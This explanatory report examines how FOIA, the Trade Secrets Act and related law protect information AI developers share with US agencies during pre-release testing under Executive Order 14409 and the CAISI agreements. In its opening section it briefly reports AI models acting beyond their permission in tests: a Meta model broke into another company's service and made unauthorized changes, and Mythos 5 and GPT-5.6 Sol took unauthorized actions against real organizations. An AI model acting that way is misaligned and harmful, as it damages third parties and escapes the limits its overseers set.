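# Confidentiality and legal protection for what AI developers tell governments before a model's release

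## What do developers tell the government before a release, and what do they risk?

In a pre-release consultation, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and a government exchange information before the model is released. In the United States, this began in earnest in 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to open another channel for models with advanced hacking ability. Both channels are voluntary. Officials want to know what a model can do before criminals or foreign states get hold of it. A developer that cooperates gives up control over some of its most valuable secrets, and sometimes over evidence that its product is dangerous. Several bodies of law, most of which predate the technology, determine who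 else may see that information and what they may do with it.

### What a developer may hand over

The most valuable thing a developer can share is the model itself. It can let officials query the model on the company's own servers, or it can hand over the weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and removing them lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who had defeated them.

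A developer may also tell the government how it trained the model, what its own tests found, when it plans to release the model, and which customers will get it first. Much of this is commercially sensitive. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods, unpublished weights, and customer lists can all qualify. A company that publishes its weights can no longer keep them secret, but it may still have a secret training method to protect.

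A hazard finding is evidence that a model can cause or enable serious harm, or a dangerous flaw that the model has discovered in other systems. One incident can produce both. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet after an outside contractor misconfigured a cybersecurity test, found a vulnerability in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. A full account of the incident would contain damaging evidence about Meta's model and a description of a weakness in the other company's software, and different laws may protect each.

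Government testers also find hazards themselves. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. A developer in that position has to care about the confidentiality of the government's findings as well as of the company's own disclosures.

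### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns the defense of computer networks, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 deals with pre-release consultation. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework around it.

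The test is a benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". After consulting other security and science officials, the director of the NSA determines whether a model qualifies. Developers cannot look up the threshold because the process is classified, but officials share their assessments with them "as appropriate".

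A developer can enter the framework while it is still building a model, by asking the government whether the model counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations that get the model before its general release, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order's text, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Some accounts, such as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe them as running up to the public release.

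The length of the window was contested. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Even a 30-day wait matters to a company racing its rivals. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the wait.

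The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Developers used to do this alone. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating who could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official said the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Under either account, a developer that discusses early access with officials reveals something about its customers.

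The White House order addresses secrecy in a single phrase, under which developers are to give access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property protection, "use" and "nondisclosure". The wording is broad, since "use" could limit what officials do with a model and "nondisclosure" could limit whom they tell, but it has three gaps. First, the order doesn't define "appropriate". Second, the phrase applies only to the clause on access to covered models. The neighboring clauses, on early talks about a model under development and on choosing partners, have no such wording, though release plans and customer lists may come up in those talks. Third, under section 5(c), the order creates no right that a court could enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets got out would have to sue under a statute or an agreement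 instead.

Section 3 creates no licensing requirement, and a developer may legally decline to take part, whatever pressure it feels to accept.

The administration finished the framework in August but has kept its text private, so outsiders know the terms mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Those people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that employees would have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that consults the government may have only limited use of its best model for a month. Officials also reportedly asked for versions as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints saved during training. This spares companies from exposing half-finished work but leaves them less time to fix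 any problems the reviewers find.

### The testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

The older channel runs through the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST also lists a pre-deployment evaluation that the institute ran with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

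On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", or memorandums of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). That legal form affects how firmly the agreements bind the government. NIST announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements also cover assessments after release and allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and many give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies that CAISI convenes, so what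 a developer gives CAISI may reach people well outside it.

The center has since changed its name again. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though some have yet to comply, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By November CAISI's page on NIST's website was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center still does much the same work, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

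How CAISI fits with the new framework is less clear. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. In August the White House was still deciding what NIST and the cybersecurity agency would do in the reviews, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Nolan reports that a mix of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews. This matters in practice for developers because their legal protection may depend on which agency receives a document and under what agreement.

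### Does the framework reach open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open and closed models and defines a covered frontier model only by its cyber capability. But the finished framework apparently excludes open models, according to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios. They said it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The framework explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

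Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that has sued for the framework's records, describes the framework slightly differently. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) refers to a review for "certain AI models that don't release their code to the public". A company can publish a model's weights without its training code, so this wording, taken literally, would include many open-weight models. It is probably a loose paraphrase, since the group itself complains that the administration has described the framework only in general terms. Reports from people briefed on the text are better evidence, and they suggest that open-weight models are excluded.

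They do not settle what happens before release, when even a model whose weights will soon be published is still secret and on the developer's own servers. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit their models, or what that would mean in practice. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), so these companies had little chance to ask. Exclusion could help them catch up with the leaders by leaving them with fewer obstacles, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

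Open-weight developers could still consult CAISI, whose published mission includes voluntary agreements with private developers and does not exclude those who publish weights. But its known work on open-weight models has mostly come after release, including the assessments NIST lists of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese companies. By then, CAISI can warn users about a hazard, but the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Consultation before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet the new framework seems to offer less of it.

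### Five risks for the developer

Anyone, including a competitor or a journalist, may use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request a document that a federal agency holds. A test report kept only on a company's own servers is not subject to these requests, but it may become an agency record once the company sends it to CAISI.

Information can also be leaked or stolen. Each additional copy of a model is another that a spy or disgruntled employee could steal, and a copy without safeguards would be especially useful to a criminal. High-security storage and access logs reduce this risk, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights once they have spread.

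A regulator might act on what a developer discloses. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Forlini does not trace the controls to anything Anthropic had disclosed in testing. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers most controls on commercial exports, so a finding from CAISI could reach export-control officials without leaving the department.

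Lawsuits are another risk, because a hazard finding shows what a company knew and when. Suppose a developer tells officials in March that its model can break into hospital networks, releases it in May, and sees an attacker use it against a hospital in July. The hospital's lawyers would want the March report. Staying silent would not remove this risk, because the company's own files would still contain the finding, but disclosure adds another copy and a dated record of what the company knew.

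Developers face antitrust risk when they deal with rivals. If OpenAI and Google each tell the NSA a release date in private, neither learns the other's plans. But if they compare dates, agree to hold models back or divide up early customers, someone may accuse them of conspiring against competition. Officials do bring rivals together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft attended the White House meeting on the framework on August 4, according to Forlini. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes joint voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September.

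Legislators have two common ways of reducing such risks. Liability protection bars lawsuits over a specified act, such as passing on information about a security flaw. A safe harbor is a rule or official guidance that sets out in advance which conduct the authorities will not treat as a violation; an antitrust safe harbor does this for cooperation between competitors. Section 3 of the executive order contains neither, so a developer has to look for protection in other laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) bears on several of the risks.

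| Risk | Main body of law |
|---|---|
| Release under a records law | FOIA and its exemptions; the 2015 Act |
| Leak or theft | The Trade Secrets Act, classification rules and confidentiality agreements |
| Use by a regulator | Limits on regulatory use in the 2015 Act; terms of testing agreements |
| Use in a lawsuit | Liability protection in the 2015 Act; rules on evidence and privilege |
| Antitrust exposure | The Sherman Act; the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act; agency guidance |

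## Can the public obtain a developer's secrets through a records request?

A person who requests records under FOIA doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency must release the records it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal to a judge, who considers the matter afresh. When someone requests a safety report that a company sent to CAISI, officials make the first decision about releasing it, and the company plays no part at that stage.

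Several agencies may hold copies of the same report. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) names five federal bodies as defendants in its suit over records of the 2026 review, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Each body searches its own files, so any of them could find a report that CAISI has shared with other agencies.

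Few requests would produce an answer within the 30-day review window. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple one. A developer therefore has more reason to worry about disclosure months later, when its model is on the market but its training method is still secret.

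Companies rely mainly on Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is both "obtained from a person" and "privileged or confidential". Each of those phrases has its own case law, and a developer's documents meet some of the requirements more easily than others.

### Trade secrets and commercial information

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in ordinary business law. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 traces the definition to a 1983 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that decides many FOIA disputes. A trade secret is "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a business uses to make its goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. It must relate directly to the production process. A training recipe (the mixture of data, the order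 of the training stages, and the settings) fits this description well.

Facts about how a finished product performs do not count as trade secrets. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit refused to treat the features and performance of airbags as trade secrets because they concerned the end product rather than how manufacturers made it. A model's score on a hacking test looks much more like the airbag data than like a manufacturing method.

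Most of what a developer submits will therefore have to qualify as commercial information. This test is usually easy to meet. Courts give "commercial" its ordinary meaning and ask whether the submitter has a commercial interest in the records, which even a nonprofit laboratory can have. Release plans and customer lists clearly qualify.

Hazard findings are harder to classify as commercial information. The D.C. Circuit accepted in 1987, and again in 1992, that safety reports from a nuclear industry institute were commercial. In the earlier decision, it reasoned that disclosure could affect the fortunes of the institute's member utilities. But in 2023 it held that the commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough by themselves, and that the information must itself have a commercial function or nature. A trial court had ruled in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation doesn't make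 a record commercial. In 1998 another judge refused to treat records of medical emergencies on airliners as commercial merely because the emergencies happened on commercial flights.

A developer's account of a model that broke out of a test is somewhat like a report of one of those in-flight emergencies. The company can argue that test results describe an unreleased product and guide its decisions about when and how to sell it. That argument is convincing for routine pre-release testing, but less so for a report on a single accident, which may embarrass the company without revealing much about its business.

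### When is information "confidential"?

FOIA doesn't define "confidential". For 45 years the leading definition came from the D.C. Circuit's 1974 decision in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Under that test, an agency could withhold commercial information if releasing it was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or to cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position. Later courts also allowed withholding if disclosure would make a government program less effective.

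In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the case about the nuclear safety reports, the D.C. Circuit limited the *National Parks* test to information that companies had to provide. For volunteered information, the agency needed to show only that the company would not customarily release it to the public. This rule would have suited pre-release consultation in its present form, because a developer that volunteered a hazard finding would have had strong protection. If the developer had reported the same finding under a legal duty, it would have had to rely on the harm test.

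The Supreme Court abolished the competitive-harm test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps every year. After a trial, a judge found that disclosure might cause the stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, as it does now. He found no mention of substantial competitive harm in the dictionaries or early cases, and concluded that the judges in *National Parks* had added that requirement based on legislative history.

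Gorsuch found that the ordinary meaning of "confidential" might require both that the owner customarily keeps the information private and that the government gives some assurance that it will do the same. He held that the owner's secrecy is always necessary. He did not decide whether the government's assurance is, because the Agriculture Department had long promised retailers confidentiality, so the stores would have won either way.

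This left most developers better off. It now matters much less whether they volunteer information or are required to report it, and nobody has to measure harm to competition to call a document confidential. But a company that gives an agency information without a promise of confidentiality can't be certain that the information is protected from release.

Lower courts have taken different approaches to the open question of whether the law requires an assurance of confidentiality. The Department of Justice reports that the federal trial court in Washington treats a missing assurance as one factor among several. Other judges have assumed for the sake of argument that an assurance is required, and then found one, sometimes by implication. The lawyer Dan Wolff read the Washington court's decisions as a sign that the law does not currently require one.

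The department's advice to agencies, as set out in the training slides of the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, is a reasonable guide to what officials will do:

1. Does the submitter customarily keep the information private? If not, it isn't confidential.
2. Did the government expressly or implicitly promise confidentiality? If so, the information is confidential.
3. If there was no promise, did the government indicate that it would publish? If it was silent, the submitter's own secrecy is enough. If it gave such an indication, the information normally loses protection.

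Executive Order 14409's reference to "nondisclosure" requirements gives developers at least an argument for an implied promise of confidentiality when they provide access to a covered model. The order has no such language for early talks or the choice of trusted partners, but the department's approach would still allow a claim to confidentiality there. An express warning that information may be disclosed could defeat such a claim. In 2021 a judge held that the Agriculture Department had disclaimed confidentiality by giving notice that it might share certain information with other bodies and give the media access to it. Developers therefore have reason to read the clauses of a testing agreement that permit sharing as closely as the clause that promises secrecy.

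General promises of openness weaken a claim to confidentiality less than explicit promises to release documents. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Boeing's chief executive promised "the most open book the world has ever seen", and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also promised transparency. In a later lawsuit, the D.C. Circuit decided that neither statement was an explicit commitment to release Boeing's documents, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), which quotes the opinion at length. AI companies also make broad promises of transparency, and the ruling suggests that a requester couldn't use such a promise to obtain a particular document.

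The company still has to prove that it kept the information private. Judges look at whether it restricted staff access, marked its documents or used confidentiality agreements, and whether it had already published the material. They want specific facts in a sworn statement, and some have rejected unsworn letters as hearsay.

Other companies' practices are a less certain guide. The training slides direct officials to the submitter's own practices rather than the industry's, while the Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* allows them to consider industry practice "in appropriate contexts". The difference could matter to AI developers because their practices vary so much. If one company publishes its biological-risk tests and another never does, the second has a claim to protection that the first lacks.

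### The foreseeable-harm rule

An agency may have to release a document even if it is confidential. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by a FOIA exemption, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* traces this rule to a 2009 memorandum by Attorney General Eric Holder. Congress was concerned that agencies were withholding records simply because an exemption applied. It left Exemption 3 out of the rule, so an agency doesn't have to show harm to withhold records that another statute keeps secret, which include some material covered by the 2015 Act.

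Two federal judges disagreed in 2019 about what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4. A judge in California held that the exemption protects privacy itself. Under that reading, an agency would always satisfy the rule, because any disclosure of private information ends its privacy. A judge in Washington held that the agency must show that disclosure would genuinely harm the submitter's economic or business interests and so discourage others from giving the government similar information.

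The first federal appeals court to decide the matter came close to the Washington view. Charles Seife, a science writer, requested documents about Exondys 51, Sarepta's treatment for a fatal muscle disease. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff had unanimously recommended against approving the drug, but a senior official overruled them. The agency gave Seife about 45,000 pages but blacked out parts of the clinical study reports. In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) held that the relevant harm is to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. He reasoned that the 2016 rule would add nothing to the exemption if loss of confidentiality were enough.

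Seife still lost. He argued that the agency must show a drop in the information's economic value, but the court found no basis for this in the statute. It accepted sworn statements from a Sarepta executive explaining how rivals could use the reports to design their own studies, run comparison trials and predict the company's next steps. One of Seife's own experts conceded that some of the material had "small incremental value to competitors". The court called the dispute inside the FDA "concerning", but found no exception to FOIA's exemptions for disclosures that might serve public health.

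The decision requires slightly more of agencies than the California approach. Thomas Leatherbury, one of Seife's lawyers, said in SMU's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning* that the government can no longer win merely by pointing out that the information was confidential and that release would make it public. Two rulings later in 2022 show how specific an agency must be. In September the Washington trial court accepted that disclosure might make companies less candid with the Federal Communications Commission, but found the agency's account of the harm too vague. In December the same court sided with the Federal Reserve, which had explained what economic harm would follow and why the source might be less willing to share information again.

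Leading AI developers should usually be able to meet this standard. They compete intensely, and a rival could save time and computing power by copying a training method. When a program is voluntary, developers can also easily argue that disclosure would discourage others from taking part.

But the rule, as Chin reads it, concerns commercial harm, not public danger. Suppose a company's report describes how its model helped a tester plan to produce a pathogen. The best reason to keep that passage secret is that it might help a terrorist, which is not a harm to the company's commercial interests. To use Exemption 4, the agency would have to show that the passage is commercial information and that releasing it would hurt the company's business. Otherwise it would have to classify the passage or find a different exemption.

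### Results that the government produces itself

Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person", which includes a corporation but not a federal agency. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the phrase excludes information generated within the government. So when CAISI tests a model and records a score, the developer may have no claim to protection for that score, however damaging it is.

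*Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969), a case about hearing aids, has the facts closest to model testing. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to the Veterans Administration (VA) sent it samples. Government staff measured their acoustic and electronic performance, then used a formula to turn the raw scores into a single quality score for each model. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, asked for the scores and the formula. Judge Croake held that the VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside. Its staff had produced the data with their own expertise and equipment, so Exemption 4 didn't apply.

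Croake then ordered the VA to release only the raw scores. He reasoned that a judge could weigh the benefits and dangers of disclosure even when no exemption covered the records. Anderson recounts that Consumers Union appealed to get the comparative scores and the scoring formula, but the appeals court dismissed the case as moot. An agency could not rely on the same leniency today, at least in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit has rejected the idea that judges have this discretion.

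A developer that gives CAISI access to a model is in much the same position as a company that sent the VA a hearing aid for testing. The hearing aid decision comes from a single trial judge early in FOIA's history, and no other court has to follow it. But the Department of Justice still cites it in its FOIA guide, and the reasoning is easy to apply to a government laboratory that writes its own test questions and runs them on its own equipment.

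Other cases favor the developer. Agencies can use Exemption 4 to withhold a document their own staff wrote if it summarizes or reworks what a company told them. Judges have applied this to government audits and to an analysis of data from mining companies. In *Lion Raisins Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Judge Tashima (2004) let the department withhold sheets on which its inspectors had recorded the color, size, sugar content and moisture of raisins at packing plants. The Department of Justice cites the case as an example of government observations that count as information obtained from a person. On that reading, it seems to conflict with the hearing-aid case, since the government produced the measurements in both. But Tashima's discussion of Exemption 4 concerned competitive harm to other raisin packers, under a test the Supreme Court has since abolished, so the case only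 modestly supports treating government measurements as information obtained from the company.

The strongest modern precedent for developers is *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), available on Justia, which concerns the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA grounded the aircraft after two crashes killed all 346 people on board, and recertified it after Boeing made changes. The passenger group Flyers Rights requested the documents behind the recertification, including four that contained the FAA's own comments on Boeing's submissions. The group argued that Exemption 4 covers an agency's writing only if the writing repeats, lightly edits or summarizes the company's information, and not if it analyzes that information.

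The D.C. Circuit rejected that limit because it appears nowhere in the statute. Exemption 4 covered the FAA's comments because the agency had shown that they would reveal confidential information it had obtained from Boeing. The court added that an agency can sometimes release its analysis without revealing the underlying secrets, and that Exemption 4 then doesn't apply. The FAA had already released two other documents with its comments in redacted form, which helped convince the judges that it could distinguish comments that would reveal Boeing's information from those that wouldn't.

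Suppose a developer gives CAISI a description of its safeguards, and a government engineer writes a comment identifying a weakness in one filter. The comment reveals how the filter works, so it resembles the FAA's comments to Boeing. Now suppose CAISI asks the model 200 of its own biology questions and reports that the model answered 140 correctly. The score reveals almost nothing about what the developer submitted. The agency could argue that the score reveals a confidential fact about an unreleased product, but a requester could answer that the government discovered this fact itself.

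The requester's answer is especially strong when CAISI finds a hazard that the developer had missed, because it is hard to say that the government obtained information from a company that didn't have it. So Exemption 4 is least reliable for the findings a developer may fear most, although some research agreements protect results that a company and the government produce together.

Foreign government agencies count as "persons" under FOIA. If Britain's AI Security Institute tests a model and passes the score to CAISI, the score can meet the requirement that information come from a person outside the US government. It would still have to be commercial and confidential to qualify for the exemption. If CAISI ran an identical test on the same model, its own score would not meet the first requirement.

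Two other exemptions may fill part of this gap. Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies that an opponent couldn't obtain in a lawsuit. It mainly protects internal deliberation, such as a draft recommendation to the NSA director on whether a model counts as covered. In the hearing-aid case, Croake held that Exemption 5 did not cover raw test scores because they were objective measurements, not advice. The Supreme Court has also recognized a limited privilege under Exemption 5 for commercial information that the government generates in the process leading up to a contract, but a voluntary test may not involve a contract.

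Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, which could include scores from the NSA's classified benchmarking. Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered, not the wider framework for early access and trusted partners. An ordinary report from one of CAISI's unclassified evaluations would not qualify. Both exemptions serve the government's interests, so a developer can't insist that officials use them.

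### How a developer can resist disclosure

A developer's first protection is to mark pages "confidential." The label is evidence that the company treats the contents as private, though it doesn't make them confidential, and it alerts the official who handles a request years later. Labeling only the pages that need it is more persuasive than labeling every page, because agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA justified withholding documents almost in full by citing a Boeing employee's explanation that even the tables of contents would give competitors a roadmap to the company's methods.

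An agency will usually contact a company before releasing its business information. Executive Order 12600, signed by President Ronald Reagan in 1987, requires agencies to notify submitters when someone requests records that may contain their confidential commercial information, and to give them a chance to object. If the agency decides to disclose the records anyway, it must explain why and warn the company in advance. The order still uses the phrase "substantial competitive harm", but the Department of Justice tells agencies that the notice procedure remains appropriate because the company is often the best source of evidence about how it keeps the information secret.

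The procedure can give a company real influence. The FDA sent Sarepta its records in July 2017, and the two spent August adding and removing redactions. Sarepta then joined the lawsuit and supplied the sworn statements that won it. In the food-stamp case, the Agriculture Department lost at trial and chose not to appeal, but it told the retailers, and their trade association took over the case and won at the Supreme Court. So a developer can't rely on an agency to keep defending its secrets, but it can take over the defense if it gets enough warning.

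If the agency insists on releasing a document, the company can bring a "reverse-FOIA" suit to stop it. As the Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance* explains, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that submitters may sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. FOIA itself doesn't help them, because its exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but don't require it to.

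The company therefore needs another law that forbids the disclosure. This is usually the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal certain business information without legal authorization. The D.C. Circuit had treated that act as covering at least everything within Exemption 4, so an agency that could withhold a company's information generally had to. But in 2019 the Supreme Court read "confidential" in Exemption 4 more broadly than lower courts had before then. Some information may now fall under the exemption but outside the Trade Secrets Act, which would leave the agency free to release it. The Ninth Circuit noted this question in 2022 but found that it didn't need to decide it.

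A reverse-FOIA suit can also prevent disclosure only if the company knows beforehand that the agency plans to release its information. Judges generally consider only the evidence the agency had when it made its decision, so a developer should include its evidence in its first objection rather than save it for court. The developer might not receive notice before CAISI's own test scores are released, because officials may not regard them as the company's information. A testing agreement could require the government to give notice before it releases any result about the model.

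### What stays secret after the weights are public?

Suppose an open-weight developer sends CAISI a file on June 1. The file contains a training recipe, a planned release date of July 1, the results of the developer's own biological-risk test, and the model's weights, which the developer will publish at release. CAISI runs its own tests and adds the scores to the file. A journalist then requests the whole file.

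| Item | Before July 1 | After July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Protected as a trade secret | Still protected, apart from anything the company has published |
| Release date | Protected if the company has kept it private | Public |
| Company's biological-risk test | Probably protected, if a court accepts that it is commercial | Unpublished parts may stay protected, but harm is harder to show |
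| Weights | Probably protected | Public |
| Government's scores | Uncertain | Weak protection unless officials have classified them |

The recipe has the best protection throughout. Published weights show a model's size and structure, but they don't directly show how the company filtered its data or ordered its training, so competitors would still gain from reading the recipe in August. If the company describes some of its methods in a technical paper, it can't keep those methods confidential, but it can still protect the rest.

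Exemption 4 protects information that the owner customarily keeps private. As an open-weight developer, this company customarily publishes its weights, so a requester could argue that it has no claim to secrecy. The company has a stronger argument that it always keeps weights private until release, restricts access to them before then, and would lose control of its launch if they came out early. That should be enough for most of June. But the company should be careful about letting CAISI share the weights more widely, because one appeals court has held that documents lose their trade-secret status if their owner allows the government to lend or release them to the public.

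After July 1, the company may still have a secret version of the model. If it gave testers a copy with fewer safeguards and publishes only the safeguarded weights, it can still try to protect the testers' copy. Its commercial argument is weaker, because rivals already have most of the same model. The danger of misuse may be a better reason for secrecy, but Exemption 4 isn't designed to address that danger.

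Publishing the weights also weakens the case for withholding the biological-risk test results. In June, competitors could learn from the results about a model they can't examine, but by July anyone with the right expertise can download the model and run a similar test. The company's report doesn't automatically become public, and its questions and methods may still be valuable. Under *Seife*, even a small benefit to competitors might be enough to justify withholding it. But the company would have to explain what competitors could learn from the report that they couldn't learn from the model, and it would have no case for withholding results it had published alongside the weights.

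The government's scores lose the most protection once the model's weights are published. When Croake rejected the VA's argument that the Trade Secrets Act covered its hearing-aid data, he noted that anyone with the necessary resources could run the same tests. That isn't true of an unreleased model, so in June CAISI can plausibly argue that its scores reveal something only the developer could have given it. By July the weights are public and others can run the tests, so withholding a plain score is hard to justify, although a comment that reveals part of the secret recipe would still qualify for protection.

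Courts judge an agency's refusal by the facts at the time, as Chin held. If CAISI properly refuses the request on June 20, the model's release on July 1 doesn't make that refusal unlawful. But the journalist can file a new request on July 2, and CAISI would then have to assess each item again.

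## What happened when a watchdog asked for the 2026 review records?

Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows how the government applies these exemptions to a real pre-release consultation. The dispute began when the White House decided to keep its finished framework private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 neither requires publication nor designates the framework as classified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who seemed to concede that the material was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

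Officials had already told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on model test results while they put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gizmodo.

### From request to refusal

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records, including the review framework's full text, the legal authority behind it, and the names of companies that had joined, been invited or been considered. It also lists the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse. The group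 did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The group also asked the agencies to expedite the request, which FOIA allows when there is an urgent need to inform the public about government activity. Three weeks later, no agency had agreed to expedite it or produced any records. ONCD had replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed, then sued on September 1 in the federal trial court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 26-3064). The group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

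It gave several reasons for the hurry. Each new model would be reviewed under rules that nobody outside could examine in time to matter. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. And the 2015 Act's liability protections, which GOLD EAGLE relied on, were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them.

The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned almost nothing from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

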